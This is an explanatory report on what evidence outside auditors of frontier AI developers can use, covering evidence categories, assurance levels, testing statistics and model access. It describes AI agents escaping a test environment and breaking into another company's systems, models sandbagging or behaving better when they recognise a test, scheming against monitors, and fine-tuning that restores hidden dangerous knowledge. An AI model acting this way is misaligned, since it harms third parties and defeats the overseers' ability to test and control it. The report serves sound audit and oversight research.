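# What Evidence Auditors of Frontier AI Developers Can Use

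## What is an audit of an AI developer, and what evidence can it draw on?

An audit of an AI developer is a systematic, evidence-based examination of the company's activities, records, technology and claims by a qualified outside party. This report covers frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind whose general-purpose AI systems are the most capable in existence or no more than about a year behind. Accountants have long done comparable work on company finances, but auditing AI developers is a newer practice and its standards are still limited.

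An audit includes verification, which means checking whether a particular statement by the company is true. It also includes evaluation, which means measuring the properties of an AI system, or of the organisation that runs it, and comparing them with some standard. Verification alone would favour the company that promises least, because a statement like "we considered safety before launch" is easy to confirm but gives the public almost no information.

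The meaning of "audit" varies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses "review" rather than "audit" for a check of a company against its own voluntary policy, and associates "audit" with more formal procedures and a higher degree of confidence. By that usage, much of the outside scrutiny that AI companies have accepted so far counts as review. "Outside reviewer" is a broader term for any independent body that uses non-public information to assess a developer, whether or not the assessment amounts to an audit.

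### One claim, taken apart

Suppose a company says it tested a model for dangerous capabilities before release. What would an outsider need to see to believe the claim?

The phrase "this model" can be ambiguous. A model is a trained network, in effect a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training produces many checkpoints, which are saved snapshots of those parameters, and a company could test one checkpoint and release a later one. Customers also use the model as part of a system that includes prompts, filters, tools and monitoring. An outside auditor therefore needs records that link the tested checkpoint to the one customers now use, and a description of any prompts, filters, tools and monitoring that were in place during the test.

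Saying that a model was "tested for dangerous capabilities" doesn't tell an outsider how hard the testers tried. If the model refused every question about pathogens, the test didn't measure what it knows about them. An outsider would want the questions, the scoring rules, the raw answers, and confirmation of whether the testers used a low-mitigation model, a version with few or no safeguards. The phrase also doesn't define "dangerous". The usual reference point is the company's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards and decisions. Homewood and colleagues report that twelve companies had published one by May 2025, and that some of the commitments were worded too loosely to check. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework, from 2023, as "speculative".

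A developer can truthfully say it tested a model "before release" even if the test ended the night before launch and nobody read the results. An outsider wants to know whether the results could have stopped the launch. That requires evidence about the release gate (the internal check a model must pass before deployment): who made the decision, what information they had, and whether they could say no. "Release" is also ambiguous, because a company's own staff may use a model for some time before any customer does.

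A model that has been tested may still be unsafe. Showing that it is safe enough takes an argument, the formal version of which is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A test result is one piece of that evidence. Homewood and colleagues draw a related distinction between compliance and adequacy. A compliance review checks whether the company did what its framework prescribes. A company can pass that review with an inadequate framework, so an adequacy review checks whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, would keep the risk down.

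Published information cannot settle these points. The main public source is the system card, a report that a developer issues about a new model, and the developer profits from the model's launch. System cards often omit the details of test methods, and some mention outside evaluators without naming them. Some omissions are justified, since a full account of how a company tests for help with biological weapons could itself help someone build one. Other gaps exist because some systems are never released to the public. Anyone can test a released product, but such tests show how it behaves now, while the claim concerns what the company did earlier in private. Homewood and colleagues point out that even directors, senior managers and employees on other projects may have no good way to tell whether the people in charge of the framework are following it.

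Even auditors who work at a developer's offices may still lack evidence they need. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions set in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from their report. Their findings may be accurate, but they could not answer questions outside the seven or questions that only the model's behaviour could answer.

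### Six categories of evidence

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and coauthors at dozens of organisations published a long paper on frontier AI auditing that includes a broad list of what an auditor might ask for. Brundage previously worked at OpenAI and then co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit that aims to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. The paper is therefore the work of advocates. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that the paper offers "only a vision" and that actual auditing standards need much more detail.

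The list has six categories. The right-hand column below applies each of them to the claim about testing before release.

| Category | Examples | What it could show about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| System access | Queries through a programming interface (API); a low-mitigation model; fine-tuning, which is further training of the model | Whether the model has the dangerous capability when an outsider looks for it |
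| System information | Evaluation results with their prompts and logs; checkpoint histories; training documentation | What the company tested, on which checkpoint, and by what method |
| Governance and process | Board minutes; organisation charts; written representations, which are signed statements by management | Who received the results and who approved the release |
| Operational and contextual | Attendance at meetings; walkthroughs of a procedure from start to finish; messages about safety-relevant events | Whether staff did what the procedure prescribes |
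| External feedback | Users' safety complaints; vulnerability reports; letters from researchers or regulators | Whether outsiders ran into a danger that the test missed |
| Public information | System cards; regulatory filings; independent analyses | What exactly the company claimed, and whether it has claimed the same thing everywhere |

How much of this evidence an auditor needs depends on how much confidence the audit has to provide. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this, from AAL-1 (limited) to AAL-4 (very high). The same kind of evidence can also fall into more than one category. A user's complaint is external feedback when the user sends it to the company and public information when the user posts it online. An auditor who reads only the public complaints can't tell how many others the company received.

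The list is adapted from a table in the paper by Homewood and colleagues, which Brundage also coauthored. That table sorted 24 sources into four tiers and rated the confidentiality of each source, from public to high. Structural sources describe how a company intends to govern itself, and procedural sources describe how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational sources come from close observation of people at work, and technical sources come from the models and their underlying infrastructure.

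The 2026 version splits API access to the company's models, which was a single line in the 2025 table, into several kinds of access, including access to low-mitigation versions and permission to fine-tune. It also adds a category for external feedback, whereas the 2025 table had no line for user complaints. It drops the confidentiality ratings, which were useful to anyone negotiating with a company because they showed where it would resist. Six of the seven technical sources were rated "high", and the seventh was ordinary API access, which is public anyway.

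Homewood and colleagues classified interviews by who is speaking. Interviews with senior executives counted as structural evidence, those with employees who run a particular process as procedural, and those with other staff as operational. This makes sense because an executive mostly describes how the company is supposed to work, while an engineer can describe what actually happened. The 2026 list names the three kinds of interview without classifying them, so an auditor who uses it has to remember the distinction. Otherwise, the auditor may record a director's account of the release gate as proof that the gate worked in practice.

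### The same evidence, sorted by depth

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, adopted the four tiers for internal auditors, who report to the company's own board and whose professional standards call for unrestricted access to records and people. An external auditor starts with no such access and has to negotiate for it. The analysis also applies to external audits because it explains what an audit can no longer conclude when a tier is missing.

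For the claim about testing, structural sources show that the safety framework requires tests before release and that a named committee reviews them, which establishes the company's stated intent. Procedural sources, such as the test protocol and the approval form, let the auditor judge whether the procedure would catch a dangerous model if everyone followed it. Operational sources help the auditor check whether people did follow it. For example, the committee's secretary might mention that members approved the last launch by text message while the results were still incomplete. Technical sources, such as the logs of the test runs or a fresh run by the auditor, help the auditor check whether the results were right.

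Each step replaces some trust in the company with evidence. Gomez and colleagues argue that without operational information, an audit can confirm that a control exists and is well specified, but not that it works. Without technical information, it can provide no assurance about the model itself. Their example is Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented risk registers and policies for handling incidents, so an auditor who looked only at documents would have concluded that it was well governed. But the attackers got in through known vulnerabilities that nobody had patched.

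Gomez and colleagues also match the tiers to what is being audited. An audit of governance relies most on structural and operational sources. An audit of the systems around a model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response, draws on procedural, operational and technical sources. An audit of the model itself relies mainly on technical sources, supported by procedural ones. The six categories help the auditor write a complete request for evidence at the start of an audit, while the four tiers help at the end to judge how far the evidence reaches from what the company intends to what it does.

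The categories overlap in both schemes. For example, Homewood and colleagues and Gomez and colleagues each treat system logs as procedural information in one passage and as technical information in another. This is because a log can show both that a step in a procedure took place and what the machine did, so its tier depends on what the auditor uses it to find out.

### How a correct finding can mislead

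The paper on frontier AI auditing argues that auditors need other evidence, such as minutes, even when they can test the model thoroughly. It describes four "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines part of the company correctly and then draws a wrong conclusion about the whole.

An auditor might examine only the best-behaved system. Developers run many systems at once: research models, previews for partners, versions tuned for a single customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than any public product. An audit might show that the flagship chatbot is well controlled while a coding agent with access to the company's servers has almost no controls. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents got out of a testing environment, which an audit confined to OpenAI's public products would have had no reason to examine. The auditor needs an inventory of the company's models, because better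 tests of the chatbot would not reveal problems in other systems. The auditor also needs some way to check the inventory, such as records of how the company used its computing power or conversations with the staff who run the machines.

Configurations change, too. Suppose an auditor tests a system in March. In April the company lets the model browse the web and relaxes a filter that had blocked too many harmless questions. The model's parameters haven't changed, but the March finding no longer describes what customers use. The auditor therefore needs the company's change records and has to repeat the tests. Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a model becomes outdated fastest, because new ways around its safeguards keep appearing, and that assurance about governance lasts longest, because committees and reporting lines seldom change.

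Parts that are safe on their own can also form an unsafe system. Suppose a chatbot refuses to plan an intrusion into a computer network, and a developer builds the same model into an agent that breaks work into small steps: list the machines on this network, write a script that tries these passwords, run the script. The model may carry out each one because no single step looks like an intrusion. Judging a system by its parts can also overstate the risk, since a model with alarming abilities can pose little risk behind strong controls. In both cases, auditors need to test the whole system under realistic conditions, and they need its documentation to know what it includes.

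The fourth error is to check security at the wrong boundary. A company's public API might have strict authentication, query rate limits and a team that watches for abuse, while far more employees and contractors than necessary can access the storage that holds the model's weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the filters the auditor tested. At least two frontier developers have lost AI research secrets to theft. To find this weakness, auditors need the access logs and a walkthrough of who can reach the storage and how, because querying the chatbot would not reveal it.

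In all four cases the finding about the part can be true, so rechecking it does not expose the mistake. To avoid this, the paper proposes auditing the company as a whole and examining three aspects of it. The first is its models and systems, including the security measures around them. The second is its computing hardware, including how much the company has, how secure it is, and what the company uses it for. Training and running large models takes a lot of computing power, so hardware records can point to a model that appears on no list. The third is governance, which auditors examine in its own right and also use to judge how far to trust the other evidence. For example, a risk assessment by a team whose bonus depends on the launch date calls for more caution than one by a team without that incentive.

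Homewood and colleagues warn that giving auditors broader and more detailed information creates security and privacy risks and takes more effort to coordinate. According to Gomez and colleagues, audits that combine all layers also cost more in total than audits of any single layer. Few companies will give auditors access to everything, and few auditors could review it all if they did. A narrow audit can still be sound if its conclusion covers only what the auditors examined, such as a particular checkpoint in a particular configuration on particular dates. A press release that reduces this conclusion to "independently audited" is misleading because it leaves out those limits.

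Not every audit question requires the deepest access. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was. Which resource helped most depended on the task. In an experiment with 1,650 small classifiers, extra queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to internals in estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently. Access to internals was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another. In detecting lies by four large language models, access to a single hidden layer (one of the network's intermediate stages) provided most of the benefit that access could offer. For kinds of lies that were not in the auditing network's training data, deeper access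 did not always help, but a larger network did.

Most of the models in these experiments were tiny, and better auditing methods might do more with the same resources, so the exact trade-offs will not transfer to a frontier developer. But if a company refuses an auditor access to a model's internals, the auditor can probably still answer some questions nearly as well with more queries or more computing power. The experiments covered only technical resources, though Goyal and colleagues suggest extending the method to documentation and logs. Substituting one category of evidence for another looks much harder, because extra queries to a model cannot show whether the release committee read the test results before it voted.

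## How much access does each level of assurance need?

ISAE 3000, the international standard that accountants use to examine anything other than past financial figures, allows two levels of confidence, limited assurance and reasonable assurance. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) explains that the two differ in the form of the conclusion. An accountant who gives reasonable assurance states a positive opinion, for example that a company's emissions report is accurate. An accountant who gives limited assurance says only whether they found anything to suggest that the report is materially wrong, meaning wrong by enough to matter to its readers. A clean limited-assurance conclusion is fairly weak evidence, because the accountant does fewer checks and so will find fewer problems. Reasonable assurance takes more work and still does not give certainty.

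The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, continue this scale upwards. The idea for the top level, "very high assurance", comes from the verification of arms control treaties, where inspectors have to assume that the other side may cheat. The term has no settled meaning in accounting. The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3, when auditors start looking for deliberate deception. At the two lower levels, they can find honest mistakes and carelessness but will probably miss fraud.

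| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Feasible when (estimates of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already; early pilots had taken place |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 if large investments began soon |
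| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 on the same condition |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty. They expect automation to make audits cheaper, but higher stakes may justify using more computing power on each audit, which could cancel the saving.

### What each level adds

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system, mostly through black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs). The company gives the auditor API access to several checkpoints and variants. It also shows the auditor the model's written-out reasoning and its logits (the scores it gives to each possible next piece of text), and lets the auditor switch off the classifiers that block harmful inputs and outputs. The company provides written representations, an organisation chart, a list of key staff, attestations about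 training and a few internal documents about the system. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, does limited red-teaming (attacking the system to find its weaknesses) and interviews key staff about who reports to whom.

This access is enough to find dangerous capabilities that show up under standard tests, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It isn't enough to find capabilities that take skill to elicit, differences between the documents and what staff do, or anything the company hides. An auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing through the API turned up no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. Accountants use the same negative form of conclusion. Brundage and colleagues accept that some professions would not call such work an audit, but include it because it gives outsiders more information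 than a company's self-assessment.

An AAL-2 auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence and uses the company's statements to decide where to look. Access becomes gray-box, meaning the auditor sees some internal information about the key systems. The auditor also gets samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated computing power, and permission to remove every safeguard. The company provides safety cases, records of governance decisions, reports of past incidents, parts of the training data, and interviews with staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. The auditor reruns some of the company's own evaluations, looks for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), and compares statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the one customers use.

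With this evidence, the auditor can catch negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined. The auditor can still miss sophisticated fraud and problems outside the sample. The conclusion would typically be positive but narrow, such as that the auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release gate for one launch.

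At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope unless someone can justify leaving it out. Auditors have white-box access to every model, including the weights and all internal components, and to the training data and detailed logs. They may examine any system or decision, interview anyone relevant, and read internal communications about safety and security as staff write them. They review major decisions, such as the start of a training run, at the time rather than afterwards, and automated monitoring alerts them to changes that would make earlier findings out of date. Auditors can therefore find most concealment and any major undisclosed training run. They could still miss a scheme that corrupts the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, or hardware tampered with before delivery. They might conclude, for example, that they can continuously observe all major runs and deployments,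 and can account for the company's computing power down to an agreed threshold. Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who expects the company to exploit every opening would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

AAL-4 audits are designed to convince a sceptic. Several independently chosen teams, with no shared dependencies, get full access to the organisation and can inspect buildings and interview staff at short notice. They rely on tamper-evident logs and hardware checks, take some chips apart to look for tampering, and attack their own verification tools to find flaws. They aim to detect even small hidden runs, secret copies of a system that lack safeguards, and selective disclosure. They might conclude that a company has kept to a ban on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities, even after allowing for attempts to evade the checks. The remaining gaps are evasion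 techniques nobody has thought of and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need such audits to verify an agreement on AI safety, and think the audits would probably require government involvement.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company claims that it disclosed every training run to the auditor. Its chips could have done 100 units of work over the year. The company says that training took 50 units, customers' queries 30 and research 10, which leaves 10 unexplained.

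An AAL-1 auditor sees none of these numbers, only a signed attestation about training. The signature removes some ambiguity because a named manager has made a specific claim and can be held to it. The auditor still has to assume that the manager knows about every run and is telling the truth.

At AAL-2, the auditor has records of computing power and no longer has to assume that the manager knows everything. If a research team started a run and told nobody, the run may appear in the records but not in the attestation. The auditor can then ask about the 10 unexplained units. Staff might say these were failed runs and idle machines, and the auditor can check that against a sample of logs. But a company that wanted to hide a run could label it as research and keep its logs out of the sample. Brundage and colleagues therefore list undisclosed training runs among the things an AAL-2 auditor cannot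 detect.

At AAL-3, the auditor no longer has to assume that the sample is representative, because detailed logs and compute accounting cover all of the work. Compute accounting means tracking how a company used its computing power, to confirm the declared training and reveal any undeclared training. An unexplained gap would worry an auditor because it could mean that the company is hiding something or doesn't understand its own operations. The auditor still has to trust both the figure of 100 and the equipment that produces the logs.

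That figure is wrong if the company has a data centre it never listed. AAL-4 auditors look for one through inspections and bounties for employees who report unaccounted-for computing power. Hardware and cryptographic checks reduce the need to trust the logs. The auditors still have to assume that nobody has invented an evasion method unknown to the people who designed the checks.

The claim also changes between levels. The company said it had no undisclosed runs, but the AAL-3 conclusion covers only runs above an agreed threshold. Fine-tuning a finished model to remove its safeguards takes far less computing power than training it, so such a run could fall below the threshold.

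Disproving the claim takes much less access than confirming it. An employee with a genuine record of a secret run could disprove it during an AAL-1 audit, but confirming it requires accounting for all the computing power. A low level of assurance therefore limits how far outsiders can rely on a finding of no violations, but it doesn't make a well-documented violation less reliable.

### How the claim shapes the evidence

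The levels rank audits by confidence but don't specify what the auditor is confident about. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (covertly working against their developers in pursuit of unintended goals), starts from the developer's own safety claims instead. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify those claims. Embedded evaluators are outside reviewers who work inside a company with access close to that of an employee.

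A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control. Each claim calls for different evidence:

- **Training did not reward subversion.** Testing the finished model can't settle this. In arguing for outside assessments of training runs, Apollo Research lists intermediate checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at training tasks, reward signals, fine-tuning data, and the developer's response to warning signs.
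- **Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion.** This takes testing, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators need white-box access to counter this, especially when the model's written reasoning doesn't mention the test.
- **No model attempted subversion during internal use.** An evaluator needs the logs of how the company's own staff and agents used the model, and has to know whether monitoring covered all of that use.
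- **Monitors would detect subversive reasoning.** Here the evaluator has to test the monitors as well as the model.

The claim about internal use also depends on the claim about monitors. If monitors tend to miss subversive reasoning, a year of logs without an alert proves little. Unlimited access to the finished model would not help auditors check either claim. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of final checkpoints could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

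OpenAI is the first company to try this design. Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they may access, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The first stage gives them access to "selected" models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems with the behaviour they flagged, and researchers who can explain the context, according to OpenAI's description, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI does the selecting, the evaluators can disprove a claim that something never happened, but they can confirm it only for the material they saw.

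Even for a single model, the right test set-up depends on the claim an evaluator wants to support. OpenAI separates three kinds of claim and matches each to a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and tracks its work. A harness that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes with a simpler harness. So to support a claim that a model cannot do something, an evaluator needs a harness that gives the model every chance to do it.

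### An alternative that starts with the company

Homewood and colleagues proposed three packages for checking whether a company follows its safety framework.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and domain experts |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
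| Yardstick | The framework as written | A light set of specific controls based on it | A comprehensive set of controls |
| Disclosure | The public learns only that a review took place | The public learns the overall result; key stakeholders get a summary | The public gets the summary; key stakeholders get details |
| If the company falls short | No delay to any action | Delay certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until it complies in key areas |
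| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The AALs start with tests of the model and examine more of the organisation at each level, while these packages start with the organisation and add technical evidence only in the comprehensive version. A minimalist review could therefore take place without anyone querying a model, whereas even an AAL-1 audit includes tests. The difference makes sense because the two schemes check different claims. The packages check whether a company followed its own framework, which is largely a question about people and documents.

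Homewood and colleagues also cover what the company does with the result, which the AALs leave out. The minimalist version looks weak on this point because the public learns that a review happened but not what it found, and a bad result doesn't delay anything. A company that chose this version could advertise an independent review while changing very little.

The six rows are separate choices, so a company willing to show reviewers a lot but unwilling to publish it could combine comprehensive evidence with minimal disclosure. This also makes the package names less informative, since "comprehensive" might describe only one row. The comprehensive package is probably closest to AAL-2. It uses every kind of source, but a review every 12 months is much less than the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 requires.

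### Does more access always give more assurance?

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) objects that greater access does not in itself provide better evidence. Goyal and colleagues' small-scale experiments support this objection on technical grounds, since deeper access helped a great deal with some questions and hardly at all with others. There are also non-technical reasons for it.

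An auditor with deep access may lack independence. Under an agreement with OpenAI, for example, researchers from the company Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, which is some of the deepest technical access an outsider can have. But the main audience for their work is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer while giving outsiders little assurance. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter on the independence of evaluators. The signatories ask that companies neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them, that the two have no other significant business together, and that no payment depend on the findings.

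Brundage and colleagues' levels set requirements for independence as well as access. An AAL-1 auditor only has to disclose conflicts of interest in the standard way. AAL-2 requires waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and the auditor must not depend too heavily on one client. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit. In their scheme, higher confidence tends to require greater access, but greater access does not produce that confidence by itself.

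More access can also change the evidence. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees among the practical obstacles to a review. If staff know that auditors will read their messages about safety, as AAL-3 auditors would, some may stop writing down their doubts. The auditor would then have more messages to read, but they might be less candid. Interviews and whistleblowing channels might make up for part of this.

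A third limit is the criteria the auditor measures the evidence against. Brown, who writes for the AI audit firm BABL AI, argues that these are the main constraint. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The example conclusion for AAL-1 mentions "reliable" help with "novel" cyberattacks, and two auditors with identical access could disagree about both words. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, and Brown notes that the profession hasn't settled how many runs are a sufficient sample.

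Brown cites the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. Audit firms could handle questions about procedure, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. They struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because there were few criteria for judging this and each firm had to develop its own. Brown concludes that people working on AI should write better criteria and stop rebuilding what accountants already have, including graded opinions.

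This criticism applies to the AALs, most strongly to the lower two, whose example conclusions already resemble the accountants' negative and positive forms. It is weaker for AAL-4, because the two levels in ISAE 3000 were not designed for an adversary who might tamper with the hardware. Brown also has an interest here, because BABL AI certifies algorithm auditors and lobbied for the Commission's approach. Even so, new levels do not supply the missing criteria. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, similarly argues that without technical standards for testing capabilities, assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. Two audits labelled AAL-2 might therefore provide different amounts of assurance.

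### Can one level describe a whole audit?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, plans to assess misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. As OpenAI describes it, METR will sample checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. This technical access goes well beyond AAL-1, but the assessment covers a single run, and the access OpenAI lists does not include board minutes or release decisions. If every element of a level is compulsory, the assessment qualifies only as AAL-1, which understates the technical work. Calling it AAL-2 would suggest that METR had examined governance.

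This mismatch will probably be common. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that embedded evaluators begin with at least three areas: the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least quarterly. An assessment of only those areas would be as continuous as AAL-4 but would cover much less of the company than AAL-3.

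Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may focus on one domain, as long as a company's audits together provide full coverage, and they want every report to state its scope alongside its assurance level. It would be simpler to give each conclusion its own level. A report could then give moderate assurance about the alignment of one training run, limited assurance about security, and none about release decisions. But a company could quote only the highest level, which is harder to do when the whole audit has a single one.

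### Who should choose the level?

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. One definition of "most advanced" they offer as an example is any company that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They otherwise leave the choice of level open, but say that higher levels make sense where an error would do more harm or where a company has strong incentives to cut corners.

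Companies' incentive to cut corners is a good reason not to let them choose the level of assurance. A company that pays for its own audit would prefer the cheapest level that lets it say "independently audited", and the companies with the most to hide would gain the most from a low level. Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because higher levels bring larger fees. Regulators, insurers and large customers are better placed to choose, since they bear some of the consequences when an audit misses something. ISAE 3000 already allows a regulator to commission the work, and under the Digital Services Act the European Commission set the level.

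Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels, so a legislator who required AAL-3 today would probably get AAL-2 audits labelled AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues propose piloting the higher levels at the leading companies. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would have government-approved standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

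## What can an auditor learn by testing the model?

The simplest way to test a model is to send it requests and count the bad answers. An auditor who sends 10,000 requests and finds no bad answers would still need to estimate how often the model could fail in use.

Let p be the chance that the model fails on any one request. If the tests are independent, the chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, the conventional cutoff. The bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, it is 0.03%, so a service that handles 10 million requests could produce 3,000 failures and still be consistent with the test results. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need three million tests without a failure.

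A failure rate of 0.03% may be acceptable for rude replies but not for usable instructions for a biological weapon. The calculation also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because 10,000 rewordings of 50 questions amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent tests.

The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Real users hold long conversations, paste in documents and switch languages, and some are attackers who search for a prompt that works and then reuse it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that a model's worst possible behaviour may be worse than anything an evaluator finds by prompting. Nobody can test every prompt, since there are more strings of 20 tokens (word fragments) than particles in the known universe. Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) add that a model may understand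 its circumstances and reason strategically, and that testing such a model is informative about real use only if the test's design accounts for this.

More queries will not fix these problems, so auditors have asked for deeper access. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a note on a paper of the same name by Casper and colleagues, argued early on that auditors should look inside a model to learn why it behaves as it does.

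### Seven kinds of access

Brundage and colleagues list seven kinds of system access. The shallowest is a sampling interface, through which the auditor queries the model, controls settings such as the randomness of its answers, and sees the probability of each possible next token. The auditor can use it to find out what the model says and what it nearly said. If a harmful answer starts with a token that has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the auditor can read that number from one query. Without the probabilities, the auditor would need about 300,000 clean samples to establish a bound that low. (The first token's probability is only a ceiling on the probability of the whole answer, which may be much lower.)

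Testing the production version, with every safeguard switched on, shows the auditor what users encounter today. Without access to that version, the auditor can't tell whether the model and its filters work together, and the 3/n bound applies to a different system from the one people use.

Testing a low-mitigation version of the model, with few or no safeguards, lets an auditor tell whether the model is refusing to answer or lacks the knowledge. Auditors need to test the production version too, because comparing the two shows how much safety depends on the safeguards. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of dangerous questions without safeguards and 2% with them. Anyone who bypasses the safeguards or steals the weights gets a model that can answer 70% of them.

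An auditor with fine-tuning access can train the model further, either on example answers or with a scoring rule that rewards success. This can reveal whether an ability that seems absent is only suppressed. Without fine-tuning, the auditor has to accept the apparent weakness as real or hope to find a prompt that draws out the ability.

Access to internals lets an auditor examine what happens between the input and the answer. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes a request. Gradients show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output, which helps an attacker or auditor search for prompts that break the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues also count the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, as part of the internals. An auditor can use internals to investigate why the model gave an answer, including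 whether it internally represented a better one, which the output alone may not reveal because a deliberate mistake and an honest one can look identical.

Auditors can easily overlook routing. Some products send each request to one of several models, and some models (mixtures of experts) send each token to a few of their many parts. An auditor with access to the routing rules can work out which model was tested. If a router sends 1% of requests to a particular model, only about 100 of the auditor's 10,000 tests reached it, and the upper bound for that model is 3%.

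The deepest access is to the model's weights, usually under protections against copying. With the weights, an auditor can compute activations and gradients, fine-tune the model with their own tools, and check whether two supposedly identical models are the same. Without them, the auditor has to run any deeper test through the developer's software and trust that it returns true results and adds no hidden instructions.

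### Has the model lost the ability or only hidden it?

Che and colleagues tested the value of fine-tuning and other forms of tampering. They took Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and used eight "unlearning" methods to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology. This produced 64 versions, and they added one published by other researchers. They tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks that change only the prompt and six tampering attacks that change the model's weights or activations. The scores below are the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing gives about 25%.

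| Version | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge, when it had only hidden it. Fine-tuning undid the best unlearning methods within 16 training steps, using at most 128 examples. The tamper-resistant version resisted fine-tuning better, but it could barely write fluent text. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also supplied a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as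 well as that attack on 60 of the 65.

Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks might achieve. This seems right for the models they tested, though all of them derive from one small model. Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, so it could have taught the model a little biology, but 128 examples seem too few to explain a gain of 40 points. For a closed model that customers can't fine-tune, the result probably overstates the present danger, but it is a much better estimate of the danger if the model were stolen.

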